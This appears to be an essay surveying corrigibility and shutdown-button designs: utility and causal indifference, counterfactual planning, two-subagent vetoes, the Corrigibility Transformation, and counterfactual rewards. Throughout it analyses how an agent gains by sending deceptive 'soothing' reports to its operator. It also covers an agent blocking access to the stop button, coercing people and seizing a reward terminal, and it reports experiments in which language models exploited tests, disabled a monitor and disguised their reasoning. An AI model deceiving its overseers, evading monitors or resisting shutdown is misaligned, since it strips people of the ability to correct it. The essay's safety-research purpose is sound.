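Giving each objective a fixed weight doesn't help. Arbital discusses an agent that counts U_N at 75% and U_S at 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. This agent scores candid reports at 8.5 and soothing reports at 14.5 in the running example. In Arbital's illustration, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, and the agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid strikes. It then acts as if it had cut the chance of impact to 25%. It can use the same method to treat a lottery ticket as having a 75% chance of winning.

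### Which indifference methods avoid the failure

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) separates three aims that earlier work had conflated. The first is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate that event. The second is effective disbelief, where the agent behaves as if some event could never happen. The third is seamless transition, where the agent moves from one reward to another without taking the change into account beforehand. Methods for all three alter the reward in simple ways, and Armstrong and O'Rourke hope to use them even with rewards too complicated for people to understand.

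Their example is a robot at a concert that hands out wristbands to people old enough to drink and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance correctly indicates age two times in three. The robot can ask for identification, but doing so reduces its reward by 1. A human also checks one guest in a hundred at random, corrects any mistake and penalises the robot by 1. The robot gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without one.

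The robot does each job well when it is scored on that job alone. If its reward is the sum of the two scores, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. This policy earns it 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to guests who look adult. The wristband is supposed to determine what the robot does at the bar, as the button press determines which objective a shutdown agent pursues, but the robot itself decides who gets one.

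Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's policy can change its expected probability. They argue that switching between rewards according to an event is safe only if the event is unriggable, and they impose the same condition on effective disbelief. For example, an agent whose score is a fixed constant whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, as if it thought heads were impossible. This is fairly harmless if the agent can't affect the coin. But the agent in Theorem 4 effectively disbelieves in a press that it can cause or prevent, and a press by an operator who reads the agent's reports will always be riggable.

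Even an unriggable event may not be enough, because the definition covers only how likely the event is, not what it coincides with. The policy that shifted presses to ordinary runs doubled the agent's score while keeping the chance of a press at 20%. A safe event must be one that the agent can neither make more likely nor line up with good or bad news.

Two of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods replace the riggable event with one of this kind. The policy counterfactual uses what would have happened if the agent had followed some default policy. For the robot, the event becomes whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot always checked identification. That depends only on the guest's age, so the robot can't change it by handing out wristbands freely. As Armstrong and O'Rourke point out, the drawback is that people can no longer control the agent through the original event, because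 the agent responds to what would have happened rather than what did.

The causal counterfactual stays linked to the real event. The robot is rewarded for serving drinks to adults and penalized for serving them to minors, but only for guests whom the human has checked at random. The robot usually can't tell which guests these are, so it does best by treating every guest as if the check had happened. The definition requires the substitute events to be unriggable and statistically independent of the rewards they switch on, so they can't be chosen to correlate with high rewards. For an operator's button, the corresponding step is the intervention do(press), which cuts the press off from its usual causes and is the basis of causal indifference.

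The method for a seamless transition takes a different route and changes the compensation. When the reward changes from R to R′, the agent receives

C = (best expected R from here) − (expected R′ from here),

where "here" is the actual history up to the change. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* states the general rule: pay the agent the difference between what it expects under the old arrangement and what it expects under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, for a change at a set time, such an agent acts optimally for R before the change and optimally for R′ afterwards. In the concert example, the correction cancels what the robot would gain from surplus wristbands, so it gives them only to guests who look adult.

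The taxi fare and Holtman's correction work in this way too. Bob's adjustment depends on where he is when Alice calls, not on the average position of drivers whose customers never called. In the coin example, an agent that builds the arm and then sees tails is compensated for the prospects of an agent that has just seen tails, which are worth nothing. The agent therefore expects to earn 5 whether it builds the arm or only watches, and it won't build the arm if doing so would reduce its earnings at all.

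In the running example, compensation from the actual situation gives the agent 50 when the operator stops the drastic plan and 10 when she stops an ordinary run.

| Reporting policy | No correction | Soares and colleagues' correction | Compensation from the actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Soothing | 17.86 | 18 | 18 |
| Inverted | about 13.1 | 50 | 18 |

The last column depends on the compensation being correct by the agent's own estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the calculation must use these estimates even where they are wrong. Suppose the agent values the drastic plan at 50 but the designers' system compensates it for only 45. The agent then loses 5 each time the operator stops the plan, so soothing reports are again worth almost 1 more to it than candid ones. If people make the estimate, the agent also has a reason to exaggerate to them how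 well it was doing. Bob would similarly exaggerate how far he still had to go if Alice used his answer to set his new fare.

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a later design that also uses predictions. It elicits the reward that the agent would expect given that it had prevented any update to its goal without losing any reward by doing so. Unlike an operator's silence, which is evidence about what she has seen, the agent's own act of blocking an update need not be evidence of anything, because the agent could do it in any situation. This condition therefore looks harder for the agent to exploit by influencing what the condition would be evidence of.

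When the compensation is exact, the agent gains nothing by either deceiving the operator about the drastic plan or telling her about it. All three reporting policies tie at 18, so the agent will send soothing reports if candid ones take even slightly longer to write.

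## Designs that cut the link between the agent's acts and the press

Compensation makes up for what the agent loses in a press, so it depends on a correct estimate of that loss. Causal indifference does without the estimate by changing the worlds in which the agent compares its policies. The agent scores each policy twice, once supposing that someone has set the button to "not pressed" by hand, and once supposing that someone has set it to "pressed". It then picks the policy with the highest

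E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)].

Arbital credits the idea to Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. Their version weights the two terms by the probability of a press, which the agent treats as fixed while it chooses. The simple sum weights them equally.

In the running example, the operator can't change the state of a button set by hand. In the world without a press, the agent finds the drastic plan in a fifth of runs and she can't use the button to stop it, so every reporting policy scores 18, the average over all runs when she stops none of them. In the world with a press, every policy scores 4. Candid, soothing and inverted reports therefore all total 22, and the agent no longer gains by hiding the plan. It also no longer gains by managing the news, because a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails has no effect in a world where the button stays up regardless.

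Causal indifference also fixes a problem with utility indifference, which gives an agent no reason to make the machines it builds obey the switch. A causally indifferent agent always gives weight to the case where someone presses the switch, so it loses expected utility if it builds machines that would keep running after the press.

But the intervention sets only the button's state. Under candid reports, the operator still knows about the drastic plan. In the world where the button stays up, she pushes it, nothing happens, and she has reason to try something else. Suppose that she foils the plan half the time by other means, such as cutting the power, and that a foiled plan is worth 0 by U_N. The drastic plan is then worth 25 on average, and the world without a press is worth 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10 = 13. Candid reports now score 13 + 4 = 17. Soothing reports still score 22, because an operator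 who suspects nothing has no reason to cut the power.

| Reporting policy | Operator has only the button | Operator has a backup that works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 22 | 17 |
| Soothing | 22 | 22 |
| Inverted | 22 | 18 |

Inverted reports lose value because they alarm her during ordinary work, which she then foils half the time.

If her backup works with probability r, the agent loses 10r by being candid, so the better prepared the operator is, the more the agent gains by misleading her. Giving U_N less weight in the sum reduces this loss but never removes it. If U_S counts a restart as a failure, the agent may also have a smaller, opposite incentive to alarm the operator, because in the world with a press, an operator who has heard nothing alarming may simply restart it.

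### Taylor's two problems

Taylor described this difficulty herself, crediting Yudkowsky with pointing it out, along with a separate difficulty about betting. Her analysis replaces the interventions with rare hidden accidents. In it, a three-sided die that the agent can't see determines what happens to the button. With a tiny probability ε, the die activates a mechanism that stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it activates one that pushes the button down. Otherwise the button responds to whoever pushes it. The agent's utility counts U_N only if the first mechanism is active and U_S only if the second is. In either case, pushing the button or guarding it makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either. It gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it has seen the button, because it doesn't know which objective to pursue before then.

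However, the agent gives no weight to the remaining 1 − 2ε of the probability, which covers nearly everything that will happen.

One result is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the operator has her finger on the button, which leads to a press 99% of the time. A trader offers the agent a coupon that pays $1 if no press occurs, so the coupon is worth about a cent. But the agent considers only worlds where a hidden mechanism decides, and in those worlds the position of her finger is no evidence of whether the button will be pressed. If the two objectives have equal weight and money serves both equally well, the agent will pay up to 50 cents. If the second objective is to shut down, and money doesn't help with that, the agent will pay almost the full dollar, because having less money after a press doesn't matter to it. Anyone with ordinary beliefs can keep selling it such coupons.

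The design also gives the agent a motive to prevent resistance. In the worlds where U_N counts, the button fails, so people may try to press it and then turn to other means, such as bombs. Bombs reduce what the agent can achieve by U_N, so it prefers policies under which people don't use them, and psychological manipulation is one way to bring that about. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic. It would also leave people without a backup when the button fails, which is when they would want one.

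Taylor traces both problems to the agent ignoring most of the real probability, which gives it odd beliefs about how presses correlate with people's intentions. She would have preferred a form of indifference that didn't rely on a causal counterfactual, but was unsure whether one existed. Arbital records a similar suspicion, that an agent reasoning this way may misbehave because it gives the actual world a probability of nearly zero.

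The resulting deception seems perverse, because the agent misleads the operator for the sake of a breakdown that will almost certainly not occur. Her button actually works, so if the reports were candid, she would press it and never need her backup. But the agent has to write its reports before it learns whether the button works, so the real operator receives reports that suit a world where it is broken. An agent that could change its reporting later might wait until the button had visibly failed before trying to calm her. Even so, it would probably do better to start early, because someone who has already tried to stop it will be hard to calm.

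### Intervening on the operator's intention

If the mismatch between button and intention causes the problem, designers might intervene on the intention as well. The agent would compare a world where the operator is content and the button stays up with a world where she wants to stop it and the button goes down. In the first world she doesn't look for a backup, whatever she has read in the reports, so candid reports return to 18 + 4 = 22 and tie with soothing ones.

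How well this works depends on what counts as her intention. If the intervention removes only her wish to press the button, she still believes that the drastic plan will destroy something she cares about, and she may cut the power instead. So the intervention has to remove her wish to stop the agent in any way. It may have to cover other people too. A colleague who reads the same candid reports could foil the plan, which gives the agent a reason to slant the reports to influence the colleague. Extending the intervention to everyone would mean imagining a world in which nobody objects to anything the agent does.

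Moving the intervention also moves the agent's odd beliefs. The agent now correctly judges how people's intentions lead to presses, but it acts as though its own conduct had no effect on those intentions. A trader could win money from it by betting that people will want to stop it as soon as it does something frightening.

It is unclear whether training could produce an agent that reasons this way. Designers might run it in simulations where people's wish to stop it never depends on its behaviour. A network might learn that it can't affect this wish, since every training run would confirm it. But a capable agent could also notice that everything except the human mind follows ordinary cause and effect, and look for an explanation. Once deployed, it would see people become alarmed right after it did alarming things. If it concluded that it could affect their wishes, it would again have a reason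 to sway them.

A different change to the formula deals with the bets more directly by weighting each combination of intention and press by how often it would occur under some default policy. When the agent sees a finger on the button, it gives the unpressed case a weight of only 1%, so it values the coupon at about a cent and has little reason to prepare defences against a backup. However, an agent with a faulty model might become certain that no press will come, and then do nothing to stay able to shut down. This is a serious flaw because the safety device is meant for agents that have gone wrong. Designers can guard against it by giving the pressed world some minimum weight, but this brings back some of the bad bets. That drawback is small if the second objective is to shut down and shutting down takes few resources. It is larger if the second objective is, say, to manufacture tables,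 because the agent will then keep giving up too much for resources that are useful only after a press.

### A planning world without a working button

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, explicitly separates the imagined world from the real one. His agent, a hypothetical system with general intelligence, learns a model of its environment from experience. It then edits the model to make a planning world, works out the best action there and carries out the same action in the real environment, which Holtman calls the learning world. Designers make the two worlds differ deliberately and can choose what to leave out of the planning world.

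When the switch is a stop button, the planning world leaves out its effect. People there can still press it, but the agent carries on. In the real world, a separate rule stops the agent when someone presses the button. Because a press doesn't stop the agent in the planning world, the agent has no direct reason to cause a press or to use resources to prevent one.

Holtman's design therefore holds fixed the agent's ability to keep acting, while the people in the planning world remain free to react. In the running example, candid and soothing reports both score 18 under this design, with no U_S term to add. If the operator has a backup that works half the time, the score for candid reports falls to 13, because she presses a button that does nothing and then tries the backup. Holtman describes earlier simulations of a related design in which the people in the planning world physically attacked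 the agent because the terminal for correcting it didn't work there.

He also gives a case of coercion, which needs no prior resistance. Suppose an agent rewarded for making paperclips considers, in its planning world, threatening to kill everyone unless they help. If its model of human psychology is accurate, it will predict that people give in more readily when they can't reach a stop button they believe works. The agent therefore has a reason to block access to the button first, although it expects the button to do nothing.

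Holtman advises overseers to watch for this move and press the button before the agent can block access to it. If the model predicts that they will always press it in time, blocking access isn't worth trying. If the agent has a good chance of succeeding, a further safety mechanism may still stop it. This mechanism stops the agent when its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a set limit, and a very promising plan for coercion may exceed that limit before the agent takes the first step. If the mechanism doesn't stop the agent, Holtman says, the agent has become unsafe. An agent that writes the overseers' reports can improve its odds of blocking access by making sure they don't know it has started trying.

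For changes of objective more generally, Holtman describes an agent with an input terminal through which people can send it an improved reward function. An ordinary planner would try to control the terminal. In his example, it can either make 10 paperclips or type in a reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 at every step. It chooses the second, and would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the safer version, the planning world scores all future steps by the agent's current reward function. Typing in a new one wouldn't raise that score, so the agent makes the paperclips.

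Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to a variable in its planning world if replacing that variable's behaviour with any other leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. By this definition, the safer agent is indifferent to the terminal's future signal. It isn't indifferent to the terminal's atoms, which it could use as spare parts or melt down for paperclips, so Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a supply of scrap metal closer by. The agent isn't indifferent to the operator either, because its reward depends on what she does in the environment, even when it doesn't depend on what she types. Unlike the terminal, she can't be of much use if designers keep her away from the agent's work.

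He also considers editing the people in the planning world. Giving them powerful weapons or allies that they lack in reality would make the agent less willing to start a fight. But he warns that, given the attacks in his simulations, this could make the agent with the input terminal more dangerous in the real world. Some real defences could instead be removed from the planning world so that the agent can't plan around them. The emergency stop is already a defence that the agent doesn't take into account. Neither edit gives the agent a reason to tell people the truth.

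### Two subagents with a veto each

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) split causal indifference between two subagents inside one AI. One maximises E[U_N | do(not pressed)] and the other maximises E[U_S | do(pressed)], both conditioning on what the AI has observed. The subagents must agree on each action, and if either vetoes it, the AI takes a default action.

The argument for this arrangement has three parts. First, each subagent acts as though it were certain whether the button will be pressed, so it is willing to bet all its influence on that outcome. The U_N subagent agrees to hand over control if the button is pressed, because it expects never to have to, and the U_S subagent likewise agrees to hand over control if the button isn't pressed. Second, until the button's state is known, the AI can take only actions that both subagents rate at least as highly as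 the default. It won't build a helper that pursues U_N and resists shutdown, for example, because the U_S subagent would veto it. Third, since neither subagent thinks anything can influence the button, neither should try to manipulate it.

Wentworth and Lorell are least confident about that last step. They worry that the AI might bet with outside agents who hold ordinary beliefs, which would give it a reason to influence the button to win those bets. In the discussion below the proposal, a reader raised Taylor's point that the AI will lose money on such bets. The suggested fix was to add a third subagent, with accurate beliefs and no interest in the AI's actions, that would trade against the other two and make the AI's odds more accurate. But nobody could say whether this would also restore the incentive to influence the button.

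Choosing the default action is also difficult. Doing nothing is the natural choice, but if that already satisfies U_S, the shutdown subagent will veto everything else. Another reader imagined an investment that costs 1 at the first step and returns 10 at every later one. A subagent certain that shutdown is about to happen expects only the cost, so it vetoes the investment. The reply was that this depends on U_S, which need not count the cost in the same way. Designers would also have to decide how much bargaining power each subagent gets.

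Each subagent uses its veto only for its own objective, so vetoes help the operator only if one of the subagents loses something when the operator is misled. In the running example with a backup, the U_N subagent expects 13 from candid reports and 18 from soothing ones, while the U_S subagent expects 4 from either. The U_S subagent therefore has no reason to object to the soothing reports, and the AI sends them.

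The proposal fixes the button once in each position, but both subagents can still influence the operator's mind. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI doesn't try to preserve the operators or the button's working order, and wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect. A reader extended this point, arguing that both subagents depend entirely on a button they expect to move by itself, and both want an accurate reading of it. People can only interfere with that reading, by cutting a wire or standing between the button and the camera, so the subagents might agree to lock the button in a guarded vault with nobody inside.

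### Refusing updates at no cost

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson holds the agent's goal fixed through an act of the agent's own. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any change of goal sent during the action and one that refuses it. Refusing costs nothing. The agent's reward for an action is

(value of the action by the original goal, if the agent refuses changes) + (a small bonus if it accepts them).

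The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. It therefore picks the action that would be best if it were going to refuse, and then accepts.

Suppose an agent on a grid has to reach a target, and a tile on the way sometimes sends it a request to shut down. It can go straight to the target or first detour to a button that disables the requests. Suppose also that going straight while refusing is worth 10, the detour is worth 9, and the bonus for accepting is 0.1. Going straight then earns 10.1 if the agent accepts and 10 if it refuses, while the detour earns at most 9.1. The detour only wastes time because the agent can refuse a request without penalty, and the bonus makes accepting slightly better than refusing.

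Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake, and that until the first request for a change, the agent performs as well by the original goal as before. The performance result assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the goal of the agent taking it. That assumption would fail if, for instance, people treated an agent differently because they knew it accepted correction, though Hudson expects this to help the agent.

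Giving the reward early removes one incentive to manipulate the operator. Suppose training goes slightly wrong, and the agent comes to value human approval of its actions instead of the intended goal. It still gains nothing by manipulating the people who approve its actions, because they have already given the approval that counts by the time the manipulation takes effect.

The guarantee depends on the agent losing something when it interferes. According to a footnote to the theory, the transformation doesn't strictly discourage ways of preventing updates that lose the agent nothing, so designers must ensure that disrupting the update channel leaves it at least slightly worse off. They can do that for a disabling button on a grid, but less easily for a report that the agent has to write anyway. In the running example with no backup available, candid and soothing reports tie again, at 18 each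 plus the bonus.

The operator's backup is a problem here too, because the value of refusing includes whatever she does after the agent refuses. Candid reports therefore fall from 18 to 13 again. Hudson also asks the agent to accept changes only through designated channels. One of the grid experiments includes a second kind of shutdown tile that isn't designated, and the agent is meant to disable it. An operator who cuts the power after a refusal is also using an undesignated channel. Most people would consider it misconduct for the agent to keep her from wanting to do this, but the formal definition of a corrigible goal doesn't rule it out.

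Hudson compares the transformation with ordinary training, with small and large rewards for being updated, and with an agent hard-coded to accept updates. In the shutdown experiment, the transformed agent usually went to the target, disabled only the undesignated tile and accepted designated requests, which the alternatives almost never did. The other grid experiment rewarded agents for picking both ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to the intended behaviour, and the large-reward agent was not far behind. The large-reward agent's typical mistake was to walk past adjacent ripe fruit to get itself updated, a small-scale example of an agent seeking a press.

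In a further experiment, three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, attempted coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Each model was told in its prompt that a monitor would read its reasoning and, if it detected an intention to cheat, shut the model down before it could submit any code. The monitor was another language model. The results below are averages over the three models.

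| | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, told it can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to exploit the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

Disguised reasoning is the closest thing in these experiments to operator influence, because it aims to mislead whoever decides on the shutdown. Its near disappearance is encouraging, but the transformed goal was only described in the prompt, so the result shows how these models follow a stated goal, not what training on the transformed reward would produce. The disguises also hardly ever worked, since the monitor caught nearly every attempt to cheat. A model that could fool its monitor without effort would be a harder test, and the footnote leaves that case open. The transformation changes how an agent responds to correction,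 but the models cheated as often as before, so someone else must still notice when correction is needed.

### What remains when the agent can't affect the button

Aslund and Carey suppose that the problem of manipulation is solved, meaning that the AI can't press its shutdown button or indirectly control whether anyone else does. They ask what would then remain of corrigibility, and give three criteria. The agent should have an incentive to shut down when instructed, still be able to shut down at that point, and have an incentive to pursue U_N as long as no instruction comes.

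A weighted sum like the one in causal indifference can lead an agent to give up its ability to shut down. Suppose a badly specified U_N assigns a value of 1,000 to a plan that would leave the agent unable to stop, which U_S rates at −500. The sum is 500, so the agent will choose the plan over anything in the running example. Making the penalty larger doesn't solve the problem, because an error in U_N can be larger still.

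One proposal is to put shutdown first. The agent discards every action that scores below some threshold on U_S, then picks the best remaining action by U_N. Alternatively, designers can limit U_N to values between 0 and 1. If failing to shut down lowers the agent's score by k, the agent can never gain more than 1 from U_N by making shutdown less likely. Its chosen action therefore has a chance of successful shutdown within 1/k of the best available, or within one percentage point if k is 100. Both methods suit a second objective that takes limited preparation, as shutting down does. If the second objective were to produce as many goods as possible, preparing for it could use up all the agent's resources.

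Their starting assumption is stronger than anything the designs above provide. It would suit Armstrong's quantum device, but not an operator who responds to what the agent does. Causal indifference and its relatives remove one of the agent's motives for swaying her, but she still responds to its acts. The three criteria are too weak for such an operator. The agent that sends soothing reports meets all three, even though its operator presses the button only by accident. It stops whenever someone presses the button, remains able to stop, and pursues U_N in the meantime.

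## Letting the operator's uninfluenced decision set the objective

Causal indifference lets the operator's press decide the objective, but gives the agent no credit for causing or preventing the press. A designer can instead have the objective depend on the decision the operator would have made if the agent hadn't influenced her. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can only find out what it is. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it refers to what someone would have written by then had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still put a note in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what that person would have written.

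### Learning that an agent can rig

Armstrong and colleagues study reward-function learning processes, which assign a probability to each candidate reward function based on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. An objective switch is a very simple case in which the probabilities depend only on the press.

A process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the average reward function it expects to end up with. If no policy can change that average at any point, the process is unriggable. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on background facts that the agent can discover but not alter. In that case,

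P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where R is a candidate reward function, h is the history, and the sum runs over the environments μ that the agent thinks possible. The designer fixes the first factor in advance. The second is the agent's belief about which environment it is in, so learning its objective is the same as learning facts about the world.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. Success is worth 10 to a would-be banker and 1 to a would-be doctor, because banking is easier. If the child knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing whom to ask. If each parent's answer is an independent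 coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the career depends on whom the child asked.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. An agent behaves identically under the two, but the matching process can assign reward functions that don't reflect what people meant. In the coin-toss case, if both parents would say "banker", it gives the child one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's.

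An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable, as a chess example shows. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the change, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The reporting policy that kept presses at 20% of runs while moving them all to ordinary work also exploited a process that was unriggable but influenceable.

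Riggable processes can lead an agent to accept a sure loss by every candidate objective. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whatever the career, and the child knows what each parent will say. The child still asks her, for a reward of 9 instead of 1, although both reward functions rate asking the father higher. An agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, but any riggable process leads to one under some reassignment of its reward functions.

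Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the problem, where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. One agent used the ordinary learning process, and the other's objective was whatever the mother would say if asked. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its objective was an even mixture of the two careers, so it went straight for the banker's money, with an expected reward of 4.9. By the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1. The other agent didn't ask either, but it went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9, because its objective already reflected the answer it would have received. Like soothing reports, the ordinary agent's silence stops a person from giving a verdict that the agent would rather not have.

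### The objective she would have chosen

The second agent uses a general form of the policy counterfactual, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. In each possible environment, the default policy, called the baseline here, would have produced some history, and the learning process would have returned a reward function for that history. That reward function is the agent's objective in that environment, whatever the agent actually does.

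Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the result a counterfactual reward function. The agent scores the real state of the world by the reward function it would have had under a fixed, safe policy. In their example, a faulty reward function rewards an agent for collecting rocks, and a user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent goes to her. An ordinary agent can gain by avoiding the user or altering the reward function. For the counterfactual agent, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. It predicts that she would have corrected the reward function under that policy, so it collects diamonds.

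According to Everitt and colleagues, such an agent can have only one reason to affect its actual reward function, which is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This depends on three assumptions: the actual reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world, carries no information about how the world will behave, and isn't itself something the agent is rewarded for. The first assumption is doubtful when an operator's opinion replaces the reward function, because an operator who objects may take other actions besides pressing a button.

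In the running example, suppose the baseline is that the agent sends no report, and that the operator would then press only by accident, 1% of the time. Neither candid nor soothing reports change what she would have done without them, so both policies score 17.86 and the agent gains nothing through the switch by persuading her. As under causal indifference, though, it may still gain by keeping her from using a backup. If she has a backup that works half the time, the score for candid reports falls to 12.91.

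But the uncorrected agent also got 17.86 by sending soothing reports. An operator who hears nothing knows as little as one whom the agent has soothed, so this design gives the agent everything it could otherwise have gained by deceiving her. If it sends candid reports anyway, she understands the drastic plan and presses the button, but the agent carries on because she wouldn't have pressed it if she had heard nothing. It goes ahead in 99% of the runs where it finds the plan. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

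The operator's knowledge of the plan comes from the agent. The designer must therefore choose between an informed decision that the agent has influenced and an uninfluenced decision that is uninformed, and so useless as a check.

### A baseline that informs her

A designer might avoid the dilemma by choosing a different baseline. The construction requires a baseline that is fixed in advance, but that baseline doesn't have to be silence. For their wristband robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the baseline of always checking identification. That policy would earn the robot an average of −1 per guest, but the robot never has to follow it. So a designer can choose a baseline that would be far too slow or expensive for everyday use, such as having a trusted third party inspect all the agent's work and explain it to the operator.

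With this baseline, the operator in the running example would press exactly when the agent had found the drastic plan. The objective is then U_S in those runs and U_N in the others, so candid and soothing reports both score 8.8. The agent abandons the plan even if its actual reports have left her unaware of it.

Her actual press can also matter again if the agent is unsure what she would have decided. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that an informed operator would stop the plan, and that carrying out the plan is worth nothing by U_S and shutting down is worth nothing by U_N. If the agent must act without learning more, carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and shutting down has 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so it carries out the plan. If it first explains everything to her and follows her decision, the expected value is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50 = 8.6. Averaged over all runs,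 candid reports are worth 9.72 and soothing ones 9.

The agent now has a positive reason to be candid, of the only kind that Everitt and colleagues' result allows, because the operator's decision after a full explanation is good evidence of what she would have decided after hearing the same things from an inspector. With the silent baseline, that decision was no evidence of what she would have done in ignorance. The same motive can go too far, and Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates people to learn more about their preferences.

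So a decision can be both informed and free of the agent's influence, as long as someone other than the agent informs the operator in the imagined case. This relies heavily on the agent's model of her, which has to predict how she would respond to a conversation that never took place. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn to make such predictions if the same stable causes govern people's corrections in the real and imagined worlds. They see this as an advantage over having the agent infer what people want directly from their behaviour, which requires designers to specify how behaviour relates to wants. That relation may not hold when the agent has tampered with the evidence. But an agent that has never seen an inspection has little to learn from, so designers would probably have to arrange some real ones. An agent that is confident in a wrong prediction could also explain away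 a real press, for example by deciding that the operator had misread its report and that an inspector would have corrected her.

Designers also have to specify the inspection. If the imagined inspector checks costs and deadlines but ignores side effects, the imagined operator never hears what is wrong with the plan, and the design does no better than the silent baseline. Such an omission is hard to fix later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it is running, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand, including exactly what counts as a parent and what counts as asking one.

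Everitt and colleagues suggest a fallback in case the learning process goes wrong. The agent would plan as though nobody will change that process, so it has no direct reason to prevent a change. People could then replace the process with one that always returns whatever reward function is currently installed. This restores real control, but it uses the same device as Holtman's planning world, where people who find that their corrections have no effect may try something else.

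### When the imagined world begins

The designer must also choose when the imagined world departs from the real one. If it departs before anyone turns the agent on, an inspector will find no drastic plan to explain. If it departs after the agent has found the plan, the inspector can explain it, but the agent may already have spent months dealing with the operator. It could have used that time to make her fond of it or dependent on it, and she would bring those feelings into the imagined conversation.

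Armstrong and colleagues' guarantee applies when the baseline replaces the agent's whole policy from the start. A designer could meet this condition with a baseline in which the agent searches for plans as usual, gives everything it finds to the inspector, and has no contact with the operator. This works only if the imagined agent finds the same plans as the real one. Over a long task the two are likely to diverge, and the real agent may find a plan that the imagined operator never considers.

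*Uninfluenceable learning agents* ties the agent's objective to facts about the initial state of the world, which raises another difficulty. A commenter on the post argued that people's preferences about long-term outcomes probably don't exist at the start in enough detail to act on, and that people can form them only through reflection. The commenter added that if designers trusted a process of reflection to produce those preferences, they might as well use it to decide what the agent should do. Another reader replied that a person's values are already implicit in how her brain works, since otherwise she would have no reason to care where reflection led.

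The objection has less force for a switch than for a complete theory of what someone values, because it is easier to predict that someone would stop a particular plan if she understood it than to predict how she would want the distant future to go. The post's author similarly says that narrow preferences are the same in many counterfactual situations, while more ambitious ones depend heavily on the details.

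### Whether later work softens the dilemma

Later work has extended the method and made the choice of baseline more precise, but designers still have to make that choice. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs. Their agent scores an action as if the delicate part were in the state that a default action would have led to, so it counts only the effects that don't pass through that part.

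If the operator's state of mind is the delicate part and silence is the default, the agent scores candid and soothing reports as though she had received no report. Her backup then no longer gives the agent a reason to soothe her, because the operator in the calculation never learns of the plan. But the agent has no reason to inform her either. Farquhar and colleagues stress that their method also requires the delicate part to be stable, meaning that effects the agent isn't aiming for are unlikely to do harm. They argue that several earlier proposals relied on this assumption without acknowledging it. An operator who depends on the agent's reports may well not be stable in this sense, since she can miss something important because the agent had no reason to mention it. The method also needs a good causal model, because experiments alone can't identify the relevant effects beyond a single time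 step.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a baseline that designers of content recommenders can estimate. The baseline is how users' preferences would shift if the recommendations were random, which approximates having no recommender. Designers can then penalise a system whose users change in other ways. They will also penalise some harmless changes, because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete. The approach is less suited to an operator, who would learn very little from random reports.

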